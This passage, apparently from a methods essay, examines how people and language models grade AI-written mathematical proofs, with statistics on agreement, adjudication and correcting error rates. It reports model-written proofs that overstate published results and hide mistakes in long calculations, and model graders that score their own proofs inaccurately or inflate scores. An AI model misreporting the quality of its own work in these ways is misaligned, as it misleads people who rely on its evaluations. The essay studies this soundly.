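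Coders can also disagree about how many errors to count when some errors follow from others. First Proof's submission 1D gave the wrong answer, added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of its length verifying that hypothesis. One coder might record only the wrong answer, while another might also count the irrelevant hypothesis and the padding, and report three errors.

*AdvancedMathBench* has annotators record the step of the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. They can ignore everything afterwards, because the argument has already failed. This saves work, but it makes the results depend heavily on where annotators draw the line between fatal and recoverable errors.

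Suppose a proof has a gap at step 3 and an unrelated false inequality at step 8. Coder A considers the gap fatal, records a missing step and stops. Coder B considers it recoverable, reads on and records the false inequality as the first fatal error. Their records differ on both the location and the category of the fatal error, although the coders disagreed only about the severity of the gap.

### Fluent and very long solutions

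A confident command of the terminology is a poor guide to model-written proofs, although referees of human work can often treat it as a sign that the author understands the subject. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes how models in First Proof's first round overstated published results and buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that some of the errors were ones no person who knew the terms would make. Six proofs by Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared correct, but experts could not agree on whether one of them was valid.

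Good writing can hide a gap in an argument, just as a long calculation can. Submission 8C was mostly clear except at its most important step, so a reader who checked the easy parts carefully and then trusted the author would have accepted it. Submission 5C even identified the key point of its argument, but then used a misquoted theorem to justify it.

Referees may also disagree about how easy a proof is to check. One referee of submission 6B thought it was quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved, while another thought checking it was fairly routine. Both found the proof correct, but their verdicts may not be equally reliable.

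Length probably makes careful reading harder too. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs for GTBench averaged 7,611 words, compared with 310 for GPT-5's. An expert had to read about 84,000 words to grade Gemini's 11 proofs and about 3,400 to grade GPT-5's. The experts told Nader and colleagues that they had trouble finding the core argument in Gemini's answers.

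This is only indirect evidence of fatigue, because a rested grader might have struggled as much. A better test would repeat some of the first solutions near the end of a session, with the notation changed so that graders would not recognise them. If a grader finds fewer of the same errors the second time, tiredness is a likely cause.

### Which remedies help

Training helps when graders apply different rules to the same situation. Ma and colleagues describe how, before grading ProofBench, two experts independently scored 108 solutions to 36 problems, discussed their disagreements and refined the grading protocol. The two then shared what they had learned with the other experts. A discussion like this could settle whether a badly explained solution can still be rated "essentially flawless". Graders cannot learn the literature of an unfamiliar field this way, though, and one expert's mistaken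 rule may spread to the whole group.

Using fewer categories helps only if the researchers merge the right ones. Suppose that two coders classify the same 100 (invented) flaws:

| | B: logical error | B: missing step | B: false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: logical error | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| A: missing step | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| A: false citation | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Raw agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.54. The coders mostly confuse logical errors with missing steps, so merging these two categories raises agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.73. Merging logical errors with false citations also raises raw agreement, to 75%, but lowers kappa to 0.43. After the first merger, however, a developer can no longer tell whether a model writes false steps or leaves out true ones. It may be better to keep the two categories separate in the data and combine them only in the published totals.

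Coders could also give a flaw more than one label. This suits flaws like the misquoted theorem in 5C, and it avoids the forced choice on GTBench. But IMProofBench and the literary study both allowed several labels, and their coders still disagreed often. Allowing several labels means coders don't have to choose between two accurate descriptions, but they still have to decide whether each description is accurate.

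Using specialist graders is the obvious way to reduce grading errors caused by missing knowledge. Schmitt and colleagues expect far fewer such errors from their regular graders, who wrote the problems and know the area better than the second graders. This seems likely, but the agreement study does not test it, because each problem has only one author. A direct test would compare the grades two specialists give the same solutions. Specialists would still disagree about severity, as the referees of 1A and 8A did.

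Adjudication can correct individual oversights. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently scored 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, using an official marking scheme and a reference solution. They then reviewed their disagreements together and agreed on final grades. The independent scores can be used to measure agreement, and the final grades can serve as a reference.

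Adjudication can remove many grading errors when graders are unreliable. The IMProofBench graders disagreed about logical errors on about a third of solutions. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each grader would be wrong about 21% of the time. A perfect adjudicator who settled every disagreement would leave only the cases where both graders were wrong, about 4.5% of solutions. But the adjudicator would have to read that third of the solutions, and more errors would remain if the graders tended to make the same mistakes.

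Adjudicating only the cases that graders flag as uncertain saves work but can miss disagreements, because graders are often confident when they disagree. Judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus could mark a verdict as uncertain and did so for less than 3% of proofs, but pairs of judges disagreed on nearly 10% of the proofs that both had graded. Unless uncertain verdicts were much more common among those proofs, most of the disagreements were between two confident judges. A second grader who independently read a random sample would find cases that the first grader did not flag.

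Publishing graders' notes lets readers see why the graders disagreed. First Proof released its referee reports, which show that the referees of 1A agreed on the mathematics, something the two verdicts alone would not reveal. Readers can also code the reports again with different categories. IMProofBench cannot easily do the same, because it keeps its problems private and detailed notes would reveal them. It could still publish the full counts of agreement and disagreement for each mark.

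### Noise or information

Researchers usually treat disagreement as noise to reduce or average out. This is right when the question has a definite answer and one grader missed something. If a formula justifies the unclear step in 2B, a referee who learns of it should withdraw the complaint. Keeping the original disagreement in the results would make the error count less accurate.

Coders sometimes disagree because the standard itself is unsettled. Schmitt and colleagues keep disputed marks because they think these still show how mathematicians view model-written solutions. If one mathematician finds a proof useful and another does not, a majority vote would hide a real difference between readers. A vote on whether a step is an error can hide the same kind of difference. The mathematicians who split over Aletheia's appeal to "standard comparison theorems" had all seen and discussed the step.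 Another vote might have changed the verdict without settling how much detail a proof needs.

Graders' notes can help distinguish oversights from real disagreements. If a grader changes a verdict after reading a colleague's note, the original verdict was probably an oversight, and the researchers should correct it. If both graders understand each other's objections and keep their verdicts, the researchers should add a clearer rule to the codebook or report both views.

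For disputed categories, reporting a range may be more honest than reporting a single rate. Suppose two graders each report logical errors in 40% of solutions and agree two thirds of the time, as on IMProofBench. Then both report an error in about 23% of solutions, and at least one does in about 57%. A developer looking for clear mistakes to fix could start with the solutions that both graders marked, while someone who needs proofs that any mathematician would accept should use the 57% figure.

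## Language models as graders and coders

A language model can replace a person in scoring a solution and in naming its errors. Researchers should test the two tasks separately, because a model can give a proof the right number of points and still identify the wrong step as the error. Scores are also easier to check than error labels, which depend on a codebook that even people apply inconsistently.

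### Scoring with a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues used the 435 expert-scored olympiad proofs in ProofBench to compare designs for an automated grader, and named the best one ProofGrader. ProofGrader gives the model o3 each proof along with the problem, the available reference solutions and the marking scheme, and o3 scores the proof from 0 to 7. The model grades each proof five times independently, and the median is the final score.

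Most of the accuracy comes from the marking scheme, which on its own had brought o3's average error down to 1.07 points. Adding the reference solution cut the error to 0.96, and taking the median of five runs cut it to 0.926. Repetition helps only a little because it averages out mistakes that vary from run to run, but doesn't correct for a gap that o3 misses every time.

ProofGrader's scores were within one point of the experts' for 77.7% of proofs, while experts who graded the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Its accuracy depends on having the experts' own marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, it matched the experts less well.

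o3 gave far too much credit to 10.8% of proofs and far too little to 12.2%. These are apparently shares of all 435 proofs, although Ma and colleagues read only 50 of the badly graded ones closely. The over-credited proofs often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, but their central claim was false. Sometimes o3 treated a fatal error, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler problem, as a minor gap in justification. In the under-credited proofs, it typically counted one flaw twice, demanded proof of trivial steps or penalized a harmless early slip.

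Ma and colleagues also checked whether automated graders favour their own solutions. The table shows the average size of the error for single-run graders, with the average direction in brackets (a plus sign means that the scores were too high):

| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
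| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Each of the three models graded its own proofs least accurately. Two scored their own proofs too high, but the model behind ProofGrader scored its own too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's too high, which shifts a comparison between those two models by 0.68 points in Gemini's favour. Its average error across all proofs was almost exactly zero, so that average alone would not reveal the bias. Using Gemini as the grader would shift the same comparison by 1.51 points in Gemini's favour.

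Such biases matter less when a grader only has to pick the best of several attempts by one model. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader ranked first for each problem averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the proofs the experts scored highest. When o3 could only label proofs correct or incorrect, the proofs it selected averaged 2.48.

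### Good averages and poor single verdicts

Google's ProofAutoGrader uses a similar design. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared its scores with those of human experts. On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, its average scores for 14 public models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages. For 170 internal Google models, the correlation was 0.87.

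On single proofs, automated graders did much worse. Luong and colleagues also asked models to sort 1,000 solutions into four categories, from "correct" to "incorrect". The most accurate model, o3, chose the experts' category for only 54.0% of solutions, compared with about 25% for random guessing. This test was harder because the models had no reference solution or guidelines. Luong and colleagues also point out that averaging over 30 problems smooths out individual mistakes.

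Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a grader's errors are independent, centred on zero and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 62% of its scores will then be off by more than one point. The error in an average over 30 problems has a standard deviation of only 2/√30, or 0.37. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation between true and measured averages is

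$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.37^2}} \approx 0.97$$

The same grader would look worse on a group of models of similar quality. If their true averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation would fall to 0.81. This could partly explain the lower figure on Google's internal models, if they were closer in quality than the public ones, which scored from 2.9% to 65.7%.

Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction, and correlation does not reveal them. A grader that scored every answer two points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of inflation in the grading of advanced undergraduate and early graduate proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven language models then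 graded the same proofs. The average inflation reached 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, the other 22.5% of the total were proofs that the experts failed. The experts failed 32.3% in all, so a researcher who used Maverick to find bad proofs would miss at least about 70% of them.

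### Cheap graders and panels

Price is a poor guide to how well a model grades olympiad proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reused the 1,000 solutions that Luong and colleagues had collected, but gave the model a reference solution and checked only whether it agreed with the experts on pass (6 points or more) or fail. On a sample of 200, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% and cost $0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and cost $32.45. Failing every solution would have given 71.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.

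The three cheap models then graded all 1,000 solutions:

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Its passes that experts also passed | Experts' passes that it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.72 | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.67 | 72% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.60 | 64% | 95% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 0.71 | 74% | 91% |
| All three must pass | 87.9% | 0.73 | 86% | 78% |

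The majority vote was no better than DeepSeek alone. If the three models had made mistakes independently at the rates in the table, the vote would have been wrong on about 6.9% of solutions. It was wrong on 13.7%, about twice that rate, so the models must often have made the same mistakes. Requiring all three models to pass a proof is a better choice when avoiding false passes matters most, but the experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed.

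Of the 45 false passes, 32 were close calls, with an expert score of 4 or 5. The instructions allowed the models to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a model that judged a proof to be mostly right but with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6.

The three models ranked differently on ProofBench than on the first set. Gemma went from the lowest kappa to the highest, at 0.73, while DeepSeek went from the highest to the lowest, at 0.61. It therefore seems unwise to choose an automated grader based on its results on problems other than the ones it will grade.

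Research-level proofs are a harder test for model graders. Participants in the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of unpublished problems and open conjectures in number theory, sent in 228 entries with 4,802 pages of written proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the written proofs for the non-conjecture problems as correct, partial or having major issues. Their combined kappa with the mathematicians' verdicts was 0.50. The team then had models first summarize the written proof and the accompanying code separately and look for conflicts between the summaries. This reduced false passes from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts, but the models also rejected correct proofs more often, and kappa fell to 0.46.

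These values may make the models look slightly better than they are. The mathematicians read every submission themselves, but they also saw model-written summaries and used Codex, an AI coding agent, to check parts of the solutions, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the kind of system being tested.

### Naming the errors

Language models have had mixed results as coders. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to code 2,857 failed attempts by AI agents, mostly on mathematics and science questions. The codebook has 17 categories, such as reasoning errors, repetitive cycles and faulty verification, and an attempt can fall into several. To check the labels, two people independently coded 42 attempts, or 714 yes-or-no decisions each. The model's kappa with the two people averaged 0.538, compared with 0.472 between the two people.

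The model's average agreement with the annotators combines two very different results, so it doesn't establish that the model codes as well as a person. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, and the published figures imply kappas of about 0.69 and 0.38. The first annotator confirmed 73% of the errors the model reported, while the second confirmed only about 42%. Whether most of the reported errors are real therefore depends on which annotator is right, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjudicate between them.

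The pooled kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on individual categories. In the main sample, the model found reasoning errors in 83% of failed attempts, while some other categories were rare. A coder who knew only which categories were common would agree with people more often than expected from the chance rate used to calculate kappa.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest a way to separate the model's mistakes from the difficulty of the task. They have two further people, who played no part in creating the reference labels, code a small sample from the same instructions as the model. For ordered scores, they also separate errors of one step from larger ones, which more often indicate a real misunderstanding. If people are one step off in a share h of cases and the model in a share m, they attribute this much of the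 model's error to the task:

$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

When the human error rate h is 20% and the model's error rate m is 30%, the rule attributes 12 percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and 18 to the model. The rule is only a rough guide, because it would still attribute half of a model's errors to the model if people had the same error rate. Comparing h and m directly is simpler and may be just as informative.

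### Coding short comments

Grader notes are not necessarily easy to code, even though they are much shorter than an agent's record. Camporese and colleagues asked four models to code 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether a piece of program code was vulnerable. The nine codes covered features such as whether the comment mentions a line number or a possible attack. The models coded only comments on which the human annotator and reviewer already agreed, which should have made the task easier.

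| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

Accuracy looks respectable because most codes do not apply to most comments. The models often coded comments based on single words. GPT-5 marked comments that contained "vulnerable" regardless of what they said about it, and Qwen3-Max mistook the ordinary technical term "debug" for a variable name. A model that makes the same kind of error might code the grader note "this is not circular, as I first thought" as a circular argument.

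More detailed instructions made little difference. Adding definitions to the names of the codes raised the average kappa from 0.37 to 0.42. Further examples and explanations of borderline cases had no clear effect. The format may have been part of the problem. Each model had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once, and Camporese and colleagues excluded several models that returned the wrong number of rows. Giving a model one comment at a time could work better, but they did not test this.

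### Checking what a model flags

When errors are rare, a natural safeguard is for people to review every error that a model reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. Automated checks flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong. Two expert co-authors confirmed 26 of these errors and overturned the other three.

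All three false alarms concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The statements Claude received covered only square numbers, but the human proof used for comparison also covered cubes, and the checking model treated cubes as a missing case. A reference solution can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, and a codebook for models should probably include a rule that a proof only has to establish what the problem asks.

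The experts confirmed 26 of 29 flags, which indicates how far to trust a flag but not how many errors the model missed. They read only 18 of the 1,366 unflagged proofs, all from the group that took a different route from the human proof, and found no errors. If 2% of the unflagged proofs contained an error, the model would have missed about 27, roughly as many as the experts confirmed. Some misses are likely because the checking model was told to treat doubtful cases as correct. The experts also saw the model's explanation of each supposed error, which may have made them more likely to agree.

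### Correcting a model's counts

A mixed design avoids this blind spot. The model codes every solution, and people code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, including solutions in which the model found no errors. Researchers can then compare the two sets of labels to estimate how often the model misses an error and how often it reports one that isn't there.

Two rates describe a model's performance on one error category:

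- Sensitivity is the share of solutions with the error that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of solutions without the error that the model leaves unflagged.

Let π be the true prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The model flags a share s of the solutions that contain the error, and wrongly flags a share 1 − c of the others. The share it flags overall, q, is therefore

$$q = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) = (s+c-1)\pi + (1-c)$$

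Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

or, in words, (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction for imperfect tests that dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated grading, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

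Suppose a model flags 20% of solutions as containing circular arguments, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected prevalence is (0.20 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1), which is 0.10/0.70 or about 0.14. In 1,000 solutions, about 143 would contain a circular argument, and the model would flag 114 of them. It would also flag 86 of the 857 without one, so 43% of its 200 flags would be wrong. A researcher can publish the corrected rate, but should have someone read a flagged solution before telling a model developer that it is circular.

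The correction assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful for categories that people disagree about. It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the full set as in the solutions used to measure them. Their sum must be greater than 1, since a sum of 1 means that the model flags sound and faulty solutions at the same rate.

Small errors in specificity matter a great deal when an error is uncommon. With the other numbers unchanged, the result ranges from zero to the full observed rate:

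| Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 14.3% |
| 0.95 | 20.0% |

Changing the sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 would only move the estimate from 16.7% to 12.5%.

With a truly random sample, the simple share of human-coded solutions in which people found the error is a more precise estimate of prevalence than the formula gives. Suppose the model codes 1,000 solutions and people code 200 of them. The simple share would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 3.7 points for the corrected prevalence, because the correction depends on three estimated rates.

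A better method starts from that simple share and uses the model's labels to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes one such method, called PPI++:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model rate overall} - \text{model rate in sample})$$

The weight λ is larger when the model's labels follow the human ones closely, and would be about 0.54 in this example. If people found the error in 15% of the sample, while the model flagged 22% of the sample and 20% of all solutions, the estimate would be 0.15 − 0.54 × 0.02, or about 13.9%. The standard error falls to about 2.1 percentage points, the same as if people had coded nearly 290 solutions instead of 200. This saving is useful but modest, given that the model codes 1,000 solutions.

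The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the human-coded solutions are not a random sample. For a rare error, a researcher might collect 100 solutions that contain it and 100 that don't, because a random sample of 200 would include only a few with the error. The researcher can also reuse sensitivity and specificity measured on one model's solutions for another model's, which saves human work but is risky.

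### From weak solutions to strong ones

Errors in weak solutions are often obvious, such as a false calculation in the second line. A strong model makes fewer errors, but they may look like standard arguments or plausible citations. An automated grader can therefore do very well on weak solutions and badly on those from a strong model.

Suppose that an automated grader flags 95% of a weak model's flawed proofs and 5% of its sound ones. If 80% of the proofs are flawed, the grader flags 77%, and correcting for its error rates recovers the true 80%. Suppose that a stronger model has flaws in only 20% of its proofs, and that the grader catches half of these while still flagging 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 14% of the proofs. If the researcher applies the error rates measured on the weak model, the corrected figure is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, which is half the true rate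 and further from it than the uncorrected 14%.

Fiedler found that these rates can vary greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. He used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with one model's rates could reverse which one appeared better, with high apparent confidence. In his simulations, a shared correction gave results further from the truth than no correction when J differed by 0.3 between the two models.

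A low value also magnifies any other error, because the correction divides by it. For Llama 4 Maverick's grading of university proofs, the value could be at most 0.30. No formula can correct such grading well, because an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate.

A fair comparison therefore needs a human-coded sample from each model. At 200 solutions per model, people would have to code 1,000 solutions to compare five models, and another 200 for each model added later.
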